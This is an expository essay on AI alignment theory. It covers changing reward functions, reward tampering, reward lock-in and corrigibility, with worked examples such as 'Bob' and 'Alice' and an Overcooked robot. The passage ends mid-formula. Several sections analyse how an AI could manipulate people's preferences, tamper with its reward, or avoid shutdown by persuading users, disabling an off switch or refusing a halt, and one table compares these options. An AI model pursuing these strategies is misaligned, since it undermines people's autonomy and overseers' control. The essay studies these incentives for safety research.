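# When an AI Serving a Person's Initial Preferences Has Reason to Change Them

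## Scoring an AI by what a person wanted at the start

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want. Most of its methods use a reward function, a rule that gives each thing that happens a number for how much a person favours it. Developers estimate this function from people's ratings, choices or behaviour, then train a system to collect as much reward as it can. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this approach and finds that several of the field's main techniques depend on the same assumption. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.

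A fixed reward function stays the same when a person changes their mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it fails to do what she first asked, and if it refuses, it overrides what she wants now. The assistant's behavior in the meantime also affects what she will ask for. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, it may earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by nagging her about vegetables.

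One way out is to score everything the AI does by the preferences Alice had at the start. The AI then also appears to gain nothing by tampering with her later preferences, since they never enter the score. We can make the question of whether this is true mathematically precise with a model in which preferences can change.

### A model in which the reward function can change

The usual model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A transition function gives the probability of each new state, given s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. For a video recommender, the state might be the user's viewing history, the action the next video to show, and the reward a click. A policy π is a complete rule for choosing actions. The optimal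 policy has the highest expected total reward over the next H steps, where the optimisation horizon H is the number of future steps whose reward the AI takes into account.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, in which the person's reward function can change and the AI can affect the change. It has five parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ (capital theta), the set of possible cognitive states of the person. A single one is θ.
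- A, the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability that the world and the person will be in a given pair of states at step t + 1, given where both were at step t and what the AI did.
- A family of reward functions, one for each θ. R(s, a, s′; θ) is the number that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a move.

The fourth item accounts for the AI's influence on the person. The AI's action helps determine the person's next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world.

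A cognitive state covers everything in a person that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs, moods, hunger and habits of misjudgement. The definition is this broad because of how Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given time, which is whatever a state-of-the-art technique for learning reward functions would produce from that person at that time. Such techniques do not separate what someone values from the rest of their cognitive state. For example, an algorithm that observes an unskilled chess player may infer that the player is trying to lose. The same technique may produce different results for the same person at two different times, and almost certainly will if those times are eighty years apart.

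This does stretch the word "reward". Someone who turns down a second breakfast has not acquired new values, and Carroll and colleagues agree that it is strange to call a mere change of belief a change of reward function. They reply that the learned function will still include any factor the technique cannot filter out, and will change when that factor changes.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have a single true reward function beneath their changing preferences that stays stable for life. Even if one existed, they argue, nobody could find it. One way to find it would require a perfect account of how human biases distort feedback, and earlier theoretical work had shown that no method can learn those biases in general. The other would require feedback from people who are fully informed and impartial, and no such people exist.

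### Two ways of keeping score

With several reward functions in play, "maximise the reward" no longer picks out a policy. Somebody has to decide which θ judges each step. Two of the possible choices are:

Real-time reward: U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Initial reward: U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

U is the total score for a whole course of events, and Σ means adding up the scores for every step from t = 0 to t = H − 1. The brackets contain the state at step t, the AI's action at that step, the next state and, after the semicolon, the cognitive state used to judge the step. Since chance may play a part, the AI looks for the policy with the highest expected U. The formulas differ only in the subscript of the cognitive state. The first judges each step by the person's cognitive state at that step, while the second judges every step by their cognitive state at step 0, even long after they have come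 to see things differently.

Adding θ to the state gives an ordinary MDP again, but a designer who writes a reward function with θ as an input must still choose whose judgement counts at each step. The most natural choice, the current θ, gives the real-time objective again.

Both objectives have rough counterparts in practice. Recommender systems built on reinforcement learning generally treat engagement, such as clicks, as the reward. Clicks reflect what users want when they click, so these systems in effect maximise real-time reward. The initial-reward objective corresponds to one reading of a common two-stage method, in which developers first learn a reward function from a person and then train a system against that frozen function. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose makers record a user's current preferences and then train it on long simulated conversations, all scored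 by those preferences. The essay *Static vs dynamic alignment* makes much the same distinction between an AI that serves what a person wanted at training time and one that serves what they want now. Its author prefers the second and expects developers to end up with the first.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in Carroll and colleagues' paper has one person, two cognitive states and two actions. Bob starts out in his natural state, with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The rewards are these:

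| Bob's cognitive state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each row is one view of what the AI should do in all circumstances. Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he becomes a believer, while Bob the believer wants the AI always to show it, even if he stops believing. No policy is best according to both rows, a condition that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

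Under real-time reward, an AI that does nothing for H steps gets 10H. An AI that shows Bob conspiracies at every step loses 100 at the first step, which Bob judges by his natural preferences, and gains 100 at every later step, which he judges as a conspiracy theorist. Its total is 100H − 200. Over two steps this is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it is 100 compared with 30, and over ten it is 800 compared with 100. When H is three or more, the best policy by this measure is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

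A defender of real-time reward can reply that if the ratings are right, Bob really is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues answer that this adds up the ratings of two very different Bobs as though they were on one scale, and that philosophers and economists dispute whether such sums make sense. Letting natural Bob raise his objection in proportion to the horizon, so that conversion never produces a higher total, doesn't help either, because the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and the escalation would never end.

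They also build a case that does not depend on which state's preferences one favours. In the first cognitive state, the person gives inaction 5 and influence 0. In the second, they give inaction 25 and influence 20. The person therefore prefers inaction at every step, whichever state they are in. Yet the real-time objective favours influence at every step but the last, because both actions score higher in the second state and the person reaches it and stays there only through influence. This is more damaging than Bob's case, since the person never wants what the AI does.

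These results don't depend on a particular choice of numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for models with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back from the second state to the first. If the person's average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will cause the change.

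### Where the hope comes from

Concern about AI systems changing people's preferences predates the DR-MDP. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell describes social media algorithms that maximise clicks and, in the process, learn to make their users click more predictably. He lists among his field's open problems how to build AI systems that gain nothing by changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell also co-wrote the DR-MDP paper and an earlier one, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, in which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that recommenders trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift what users like. The essay *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* gives the example of a cooking AI that never has to bake a cake again because it can easily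 persuade its owner to order toast.

In each of these cases, the AI gains because the altered person does the scoring. The obvious remedy is to score by the person's initial preferences instead. If we score Bob's case by θ₀, his natural state, every showing of conspiracies scores −100, including the tenth. Ten steps of this total −1,000, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The converted Bob's enthusiasm adds nothing to the score, so the AI gains nothing by creating it.

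Carroll and colleagues find this reasoning in a 2021 paper by Everitt and co-authors, who proposed several ways to keep an AI from tampering with the feedback it learns from. One of their algorithms is essentially the same as the initial-reward objective. It leaves the AI "unaware", when planning, that the person's reward function could ever change. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar, older view, the present-aim theory, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On this view, a rational person acts on the aims they have now and gives no special weight to the aims they will have later. Parfit was writing about people choosing for themselves, without an assistant.

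### What counts as an incentive to influence

Testing the hope requires a definition of influence. People change even without an AI, so Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is how the person's cognitive state would develop under that policy. Formally, it is the probability of each possible sequence of states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, given inaction. A policy influences the reward if it changes any of those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the reward.

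If even one optimal policy lets the person's preferences evolve naturally, then under this definition the AI has no incentive to influence them, because it can do as well as possible without doing so. Influence is measured against that natural evolution, so keeping a preference unchanged can also count as influence. If Alice would have tired of salad by herself, an AI that keeps her keen on it is influencing her.

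The baseline is hard to define for deployed systems. Researchers have compared social media feeds with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all, and they still disagree about which baseline to use. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and recommend more caution wherever "doing nothing" has no clear meaning.

Bob's case is clearer. Under inaction, he is certain to stay in his natural state. With real-time reward and three or more steps, the AI has an incentive to convert him, because the only optimal policy does so. Initial reward removes that incentive, since the only optimal policy is then inaction.

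The definition is broader than the everyday sense of "incentive". Suppose an objective rewards an AI only for acting at random, and random behaviour happens to change people. Under the definition, there is an incentive for influence, even though the change adds nothing to the score. This is side-effect influence, a by-product of actions the AI would have chosen anyway. Influence is instrumental when changing someone's preferences helps bring about something else that is rewarded. The real-time AI's conversion of Bob is instrumental because the AI accepts a loss of 100 at the first step to get more reward later from a converted Bob.

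Initial reward looks less safe when Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. If the AI did nothing, he would return to his natural state after one step. But his initial reward function gives 100 each time the AI shows him conspiracies, so the optimal policy shows them forever and he stays a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, which means keeping a person in a cognitive state they would otherwise have left. By their definition, it is an incentive for influence. The influence is only a side effect, though, because the score rewards showing conspiracies and would be the same whatever happened to Bob's beliefs.

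A defender of the hope could accept that, since the hope was only that the AI would have no reason to change anyone. Carroll and colleagues reject the hope itself. They argue that an AI that maximises the starting reward function can have reason to push a person away from the preferences it serves, because the person may reach the outcomes those preferences rate highest only by coming to want something else. The changed person may then be arbitrarily unhappy with everything the AI does to serve their original preferences.

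## Why a fixed score does not remove the motive

Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences stops it from raising its score by changing the person who does the scoring, which is what the real-time objective led it to do to Bob. But Bob is unusual because he only watches what the AI shows him and rates it. Alice shops, cooks, orders in and skips her evening walk, and all of this affects her health, which is scored by her initial preferences. If what she does depends on her later desires, an AI serving her initial preferences may still raise its score by changing those desires.

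### Reading incentives off a diagram

Researchers trace such connections with causal influence diagrams, graphs in which squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for events. Arrows show what can affect what, except that an arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker knows when deciding. The arrows never form a loop.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, and the lecturer wants good results. Illness among the students also affects attendance. The lecturer would gladly cure them all, but under the paper's definition has no incentive to control illness, because the decision cannot affect it. The definition requires that controlling a variable be both useful and possible. An earlier definition left out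 the second requirement, so a chess program always counted as having an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the same two conditions to instrumental goals, meaning things an AI pursues as a means to reward. An AI has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from the AI's decision, through the event, to a reward.

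A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow from one node to another means only that the second may depend on the first. In a particular case, the dependence may be zero.

To establish that one exists, we need numbers as well as arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive by comparing two expected rewards:

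E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

U is the AI's total reward and X is the variable in question. U(X_d) is the total reward if the AI acts as it actually does, but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, d. The incentive exists if the expected values of U and U(X_d) differ for every optimal policy, given what the AI knows when it decides. For the lecturer, this means asking whether the test results would change if the lecture were still given in the hall but had the attendance that an online lecture would have had.

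Their example is a recommender system that earns reward from clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and therefore easier to predict. They then change the reward to the clicks that a separate model predicts for the original, uninfluenced user. The system can no longer increase its reward by changing the user's opinions, so the incentive to change them disappears. The initial-reward objective is meant to work the same way on a larger scale. The change works in this example because opinions in the diagram affect only clicks.

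### An AI that judges the future by its present reward function

The most careful defence of a fixed score is in the reward-tampering paper, where Carroll and colleagues found the idea. The paper is about an AI whose reward function is a program on a computer. Such an AI may find it easier to alter the program than to do its task.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an AI can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program starts by rewarding rocks. A user standing in the grid corrects the program if the AI passes by. The AI can also step on two tiles, one that switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1 and one that does the same for diamonds. An AI that maximises whatever reward it receives at each step will set both rewards to +1 and then collect all the rocks and diamonds.

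In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a solution in which the AI judges its whole future by the reward function it has now. At step k, it maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₜ is the setting of the AI's reward program at that step. This is almost the same as switching from real-time reward to initial reward, except that this AI freezes its reward function anew at every step. If the function changes anyway, the AI's later decisions follow the new one.

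An AI of this kind can therefore undo its own work, pushing rocks into the goal area at one step and clearing them out after the user corrects it. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of handling this, which differ in whether the AI plans for later changes to its objective.

If the AI takes into account future changes to its reward function, it has a reason to prevent them, because its present function scores the future highest when its later decisions serve that same function. Its action at step 1 affects its reward function at step 2, which affects its action at step 2 and therefore the state of the world at step 3. The step-1 function then assigns a reward to that state. In the grid, this AI stays away from the user and keeps gathering rocks.

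The alternative AI plans as if its present reward function will determine all its later actions. Its plans contain no link from a later reward function to a later action, so the path is broken. This AI does not avoid the user or step on the tiles, and after the correction it gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

Both results rest on assumptions about the reward function:

1. It is private. It cannot directly affect the state of the world, and matters only through what the AI does.
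2. It is uninformative. It carries no information about how the world will develop.
3. It is state-based. The reward for a step depends on the state of the world at that step, and not on what the reward function has become by then.

Everitt and colleagues claim that, under all three assumptions, an AI that plans for changes to its objective can have only one instrumental goal concerning its reward function, which is to preserve it (Claim 2). They also claim that an AI that ignores such changes has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function (Claim 3). Claim 3 needs only the first and third assumptions.

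Claim 2 uses the word "preserve" loosely. According to a footnote, a different later function would serve just as well, provided that the actions that are best by the later function are also best by the earlier one. The AI needs to take the right actions later, and keeping its function is a reliable way to ensure this because it always acts optimally on whatever function it has.

### When the reward function is inside a person

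Everitt and colleagues say that their assumptions are easy to miss and that breaking them leads to failures. For example, if an AI's reward function is not private, the AI might change it to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

For a program on a computer, privacy is a reasonable assumption. For Alice it is false. Her reward function is in a living person who acts on it, and what she wants on Wednesday largely decides what she eats on Wednesday. We can draw the path in words:

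AI's action → Alice's later desire → Alice's action → outcome → reward by her initial preferences

Suppose an AI is scored by the preferences a user had in January. Something it says to her on Tuesday changes her appetite by Wednesday, so she cooks instead of ordering in and her blood pressure falls, an outcome that scores highly by her January preferences. Her later preferences are not used to calculate the score, but they change what she does, which affects the outcomes being scored. The AI can cause the change in desire, and the change can raise its reward, so both conditions for an instrumental goal may hold.

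This path resembles that of the rock-gathering AI, but it runs through a person's later decisions instead of the AI's own. The remedy for that AI is to plan as though it will control all its own later actions, which doesn't help here because the AI will never control Alice's. It could instead plan as though she would always act on her initial preferences. That would remove the motive, but the AI would then predict her badly. Several of the remedies that cut the causal path have this drawback in some form.

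Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make a more general argument in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. People's preferences are one of their main examples. They argue that leaving the delicate part out of the reward function is not enough, because instrumental incentives emerge when that part interacts with the rest of the world. They also observe that research on reward tampering often assumes that this interaction does not occur. Everitt is an author of both papers, so this observation is more a correction to the scope of the other paper's claim than a disagreement with it.

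Of the other two assumptions, the DR-MDP guarantees the state-based one, because the formula R(s, a, s′; θ₀) has no term for what the person later wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. A smoker who wishes to stop craving cigarettes has a preference about their own preferences, which the model can express only indirectly. If designers wrote such a wish into the score, changing the smoker's desires would become a goal in itself rather than just a means.

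The assumption that a person's preferences are uninformative often fails. For instance, a person's cravings may reveal something about their health, and an AI could have reason to provoke a reaction and learn from it.

This also explains why initial reward looked so safe in Bob's case. The model of his case has only one world state, so his desires can't affect it. The same holds in any DR-MDP where the chance of each next world state depends on the present state and the AI's action but not on θ. At the last step, the expected score of each action by θ₀ is the same whatever the person currently wants. The best score available from the step before is therefore also the same, and so on back to the start. So when a person's desires don't affect the world, a fixed score does remove the AI's motive to change them, and any change its actions cause is a by-product.

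### When influence pays

A path of arrows shows only that influence might be worthwhile. Neither Everitt and colleagues nor Carroll and colleagues say in general when influence is worthwhile under initial reward, but a general condition follows from their definitions.

Suppose for now that Alice's desires affect the world only through what she does. A joint plan specifies what she and the AI each do at every step, as if someone could choose both sets of actions freely. Let W be the expected score of the best joint plan, as judged by θ₀. No policy of the AI can score more than W, because whatever Alice comes to want, she and the AI will carry out some joint plan.

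If Alice, acting on her initial preferences, would do her part in that plan anyway, the AI reaches W by doing its own part, and no change in her desires can raise the score. So a fixed score can remove the motive to change people's desires even when they act, as long as they act well enough.

If she would not do her part, the AI may gain by changing her desires. Let N be the best expected score it can reach while leaving her desires to develop as they would have without it, and let I be the best it can reach by changing them. If I is greater than N, every optimal policy includes influence. If they are equal, at least one optimal policy leaves her desires alone, so by Carroll and colleagues' definition there is no incentive. The difference between I and N is the score her changed behaviour adds minus the score lost in changing her, both measured by θ₀.

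Suppose that, by Alice's initial preferences, a home-cooked dinner scores 10 and fast food scores 0. She means to cook every evening but manages it only four times in ten, so her average is 4 an evening. The AI can either leave her alone or spend one evening frightening her about what fast food does to her arteries. She hates that evening, which scores −6. Afterwards fast food disgusts her and she cooks nine times in ten, so her average rises to 9.

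Over H evenings, leaving her alone scores 4H and frightening her on the first evening scores 9(H − 1) − 6. Over two evenings, leaving her alone scores 8 and frightening her scores 3, so the AI leaves her alone. Over three, both options score 12. Over four, the scores are 16 and 21, and over ten they are 40 and 75. When there are four or more evenings, every optimal policy includes frightening her. The score counts her initial dislike of being frightened as a 10-point loss on the first evening, but a long enough horizon makes up for it.

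Carroll and colleagues describe the same kind of trade-off for real-time reward, where influence has an "opportunity cost" in short-term reward that later gains have to exceed. Their theorem about long horizons covers only that objective, but the same reasoning applies to a fixed score. If a change lasts and raises the average score per step, measured by θ₀, the total gain grows with the horizon while a one-off loss does not.

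The comparison depends on N as much as on I. If the AI could serve Alice a home-cooked dinner every evening at no cost, and she ate it, N would be 10H and frightening her would achieve nothing. The motive to change people is therefore strongest where an AI has no good substitute for what they do themselves, such as Alice's walks.

There are at least three ways in which people may not already do their part, or doing it may not be enough.

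One reason is that people are bad at acting on their wants. They forget, procrastinate and misjudge, like Alice with her four dinners in ten, or Carroll and colleagues' characters who drink less water than they aim to or never start on the poetry they long to write. In this, people differ most from the AI in Claim 2, which acts optimally on its reward function, so that preserving the function secures the right actions. The desires that lead a person to the right actions may not be the ones that rate those actions highest. An AI that serves the person's initial desires may then do better by replacing them.

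A person's preferences also change over time. Even if Alice acts faultlessly on her preferences in March, they may no longer be the ones she had in January. An AI scored by her January preferences can score higher by preventing that change, so locking in her preferences can be a means to a higher score as well as a by-product of seeking one. Carroll and colleagues sketch such a case in the cooking game Overcooked. A player who at first cares only about delivering plates would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it, so a robot scored by the player's initial preferences has reason to block the player's way to the onions.

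Finally, other people respond to what someone wants. A seller who can see that a buyer loves a house will hold out for more money. Even if the buyer bargains perfectly, an AI that serves the buyer's original wish to get the house cheaply can gain by making the buyer less enthusiastic. W is no longer an upper limit in this case, because the buyer's desire affects the outcome directly as well as through the buyer's choices. This is the human counterpart of the AI that alters its reward function to seem cooperative.

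### Telling a means from a by-product

An AI may change someone's desires without gaining anything from the change. The influence is a side effect if the AI would act the same way even if the person's desires could not change, and instrumental if it would not. If nothing the AI did could alter Alice's appetite, frightening her would lose 10 points and bring no benefit, so the AI would stop. Its influence on her desires is therefore instrumental. Bob's lock-in is a side effect, because an AI serving his initial taste for conspiracies would keep showing them to him even if his beliefs could not change.

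*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar test for what an AI intends. In its simplest form, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that action also certain to bring about the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurance money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

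They also give a version that doesn't require knowing the agent's goals, in which an observer fixes the outcome and watches whether the behaviour changes. They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. An AI trained only on levels with the coin at the far end kept running to the end even when experimenters put the coin right in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another AI, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it.

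Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model answered the question about aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

Ward and colleagues' test makes the outcome certain, while the test for Alice and Bob makes the change in desire impossible. The two tests usually agree, but not always. Suppose an AI fills Alice's kitchen with vegetables. Seeing them every day gives her a taste for them, and without that taste she would let them rot. If her taste could not change, the AI would stop buying them, so it was relying on the change. If her taste were certain to change anyway, the AI would still buy them, because she would need something to cook.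 A tester who only made the change certain could therefore mistake it for a side effect when it was a means.

It also matters how the behaviour differs. With a person's desires held fixed, an AI might do more of what it was already doing, because its actions no longer cause a change that lowers its score. In that case, the change was an unwanted side effect that the AI tolerated. Influence is instrumental when the AI gives up an action because the action can no longer change the person's desires.

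In practice, it is hard to fix one thing without changing others. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it complied, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A more natural explanation is that the added sentence also told the model something about the user, but the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Telling an AI that Alice's tastes will never change could likewise change its other beliefs about her.

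### What the model of changing preferences leaves open

This test requires information that a DR-MDP does not contain. The transition function of a DR-MDP gives the joint probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state, but it does not specify whether the change in the person led to the change in the world or the other way round.

Suppose that if the AI acts, there is an 80% chance that by the next step Alice has both eaten vegetables and come to like them, and a 20% chance of neither. If the AI does nothing, neither happens. The same transition function could describe two different stories. In the first, the AI talks Alice into liking vegetables, and so she eats them. Her new taste is a means to her eating them, so if we hold her tastes fixed, she eats none. In the second, the AI puts vegetables on her plate, and she eats them and finds that she likes them. Her new taste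 is a side effect, so she is just as likely to eat them if we hold her tastes fixed.

Shorter time steps would help, because the function shows how the next state of the world depends on the person's present desires. But to apply the test, we also need to know what would have happened to the world if the person's desires had turned out differently. A diagram can supply this if it has a rule for each event that determines the event from its direct causes and chance. Such rules are harder to find for real people. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify how much of an action's effect passes along a particular path when the effect takes more than one time step.

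Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem, because their definition of an incentive only compares optimal policies with inaction, and the transition function is enough for that. They describe their definition as broader than the instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. In one respect it is also narrower. The instrumental control incentive depends on whether a change in desires would affect the score, leaving aside what it would cost to bring about. The two can therefore disagree in both directions, as these cases under initial reward show:

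| Case | Does every optimal policy change the person's desires? | Would the change in desires by itself affect the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, starting as a conspiracy theorist | Yes | No |
| Alice, over two evenings | No | Yes |
| Alice, over ten evenings | Yes | Yes |

In the two-evening case, the AI would score 5 more points on the second evening if Alice had become health-conscious, but it would lose 10 points by frightening her into it. The AI therefore has an instrumental control incentive, but not an incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense. It would have both if it could persuade her by a method that lost fewer than 5 points.

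Carroll and colleagues accept that initial reward removes "direct" incentives for influence, since the AI no longer gains by altering the reward function that scores it. But in Alice's case, the AI frightens her over ten evenings because of what the change in her desires will lead her to do. The change is a means to maximising the initial-reward objective, which the AI does exactly, rather than a side effect.

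Carroll and colleagues count side effects too, because they doubt an assumption in much of the earlier work that accidental influence is less harmful than influence an AI gains from. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "stable" if accidental influence on it is less harmful in this way, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and influences pull them in many directions. Carroll and colleagues are less confident, and point out that stability seems to fail in Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender system. One ordinary behaviour that does harm is enough to show that something is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues regard proving that something is stable as an open problem.

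## Changing wants so that the person does not interfere

If Alice loses interest in her health, she can not only fail to cook but also cancel the vegetable delivery, tell her assistant to drop the project, or delete the assistant. Each of these is a bad outcome by the preferences she had in January. An AI that serves those preferences can wait until she acts and then argue or refuse, or it can act earlier so that she never wants to interfere.

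### Reward lock-in

An AI that serves Bob's initial taste for conspiracies locks him in as a believer. Carroll and colleagues consider a small chance that he returns anyway to his natural state, in which he wants the AI to stop. The best policy by his initial preferences is still to show him conspiracies, which turns him back into a believer.

If Bob could also close the app, the AI would have a second reason to keep him a believer, since a believer leaves the app open.

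Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that could have a reason to change its user's wants so that he does not interfere. The user, Charlie, endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when the makers record his preferences. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more encouragement.

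Carroll and colleagues adapted the term "reward lock-in" from "value lock-in", which writers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill use for the danger that advanced AI fixes a whole civilisation's values in place. Reward lock-in concerns one person's dealings with one system over time. It covers moods and beliefs as well as values, since a cognitive state includes all three. The two kinds of lock-in could overlap if a system were used across a society and dealt with people for long enough. Until then, someone in Charlie's position still has friends, books and other software that might change his mind, whereas a society whose members were all locked in the same way would have few such influences left.

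### The player who might come to like onions

In the cooperative video game Overcooked, players put onions into pots and carry the finished soup to a counter on a plate. Carroll and colleagues use a version with one human player and one robot, in which the player cares about the team's score and also about which job they do themselves. A single number θ between 0 and 1 describes their taste for onions:

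R = change in score + θ × (onions delivered) + (1 − θ) × (plates delivered)

Doing a job makes the player enjoy it more. Each onion the player delivers moves θ to (1 + θ)/2, halfway to 1, and each plate moves it to θ/2, halfway to 0. A soup needs three onions and one plate, and adds 25 points to the score. If the robot does whichever job the player doesn't, one soup is worth the following to players with different tastes:

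| θ | Player delivers the plate | Player delivers the three onions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 25.75 | 25.75 |
| 1/2 | 25.5 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 28 |

The player begins at θ = 0, caring only about plates. While exploring, they find a supply of onions in a corner of the kitchen. Dropping one into a pot on the way back would take almost no extra effort and would help the team. But it would also move θ from 0 to 1/2, past the point at which onions become the better job. The player would then want to keep delivering onions, and every later soup would be worth 25 instead of 26 by their initial preferences. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore has reason to block the player's way to the pot. A robot that maximises real-time reward instead gains by blocking the plates until the player gives up and learns to like onions.

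The motive to block the onion is weak on these numbers. If the team lost a whole soup by blocking the player, blocking would be worthwhile only with more than 26 soups still to make. In a shorter game, it would be worthwhile only if the team lost almost nothing by it.

When the robot succeeds, the player's taste does not change. This still counts as influence, because θ would have risen from 0 to 1/2 if the robot had done nothing.

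Comparing the robot's behavior with inaction also counts ordinary teamwork as influence. If the robot stood still all game, the player would have to make soup alone, and the first soup would take θ to 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 with the onions and back to 7/16 with the plate. So a robot that fetches every onion influences the player too. But only the blocking is instrumental. If the player's taste were fixed, the robot would still fetch onions, because the player likes delivering plates, but it would no longer block the player, because a stray onion in the pot helps the team.

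### When the person can stop the AI

Suppose that a plan scores 10 under θ₀ if the AI finishes it and 0 if the person halts it, and that there is a 30% chance the person will change their mind and halt it. If the AI leaves the person alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it can prevent this change of mind, but doing so lowers the score under θ₀ by c, it scores 10 − c. Influencing the person therefore gives the AI a higher expected score if c is less than 3.

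More generally, influence pays if

(p − q) × (V − S) > c

where p is the chance of a halt without influence, q is the chance with it, V is the plan's value if the AI finishes it and S is its value if the person stops it. A plan that keeps half its value when interrupted has S = 5, and then influence has to cost less than 1.5. The motive therefore shrinks if stopping does little damage. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* states the underlying point as a proposition: *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent will not shut down immediately if carrying on has a strictly higher expected value.

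Changing the person's mind is only one way to prevent a halt. The costs below are invented, but they show how the options compare:

| What the AI does | Cost by θ₀ | Chance that the person halts the plan | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0 | 30% | 7 |
| Persuades the person in advance | 1 | 5% | 8.5 |
| Disables the off switch in advance | 4 | 0% | 6 |
| Refuses when the person tries to stop it | 8, but only if they try | 0% | 7.6 |

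Persuasion does best here because the person initially has a strong preference against losing control and almost none against a reassuring conversation. Refusal's one advantage is that its penalty applies only in the 30% of cases where the person tries to stop the plan. Refusal would beat persuasion if that penalty were less than 5.

Alice's assistant may lose nothing by refusing, since she asked it in January to turn down any later request for unhealthy food. As long as refusal works, the assistant has no need to change her appetite. But Alice can order from another app or delete the assistant, and refusal can't prevent either. Similarly, an off switch that the AI cannot disable or ignore removes the last two rows of the table and leaves persuasion as the only way to do better than comply. The more firmly a person controls such an AI, the more it stands to gain from changing how they want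 to use that control. The switch would still work perfectly and pass any inspection after the AI had persuaded people not to want to press it.

### Manipulating whoever holds the switch

Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term. Under its definition, a corrigible AI must obey shutdown commands, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, must preserve their ability to correct it, and should repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage.

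They study a model with three steps. The AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. It receives its normal reward if they don't press the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if they do. Soares and colleagues then add a manipulative action, which costs the AI some normal reward but makes a press less likely. They prove that the AI will prefer this action if the reward for shutting down is too low. Their condition is

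δ × (v − r) > p × χ

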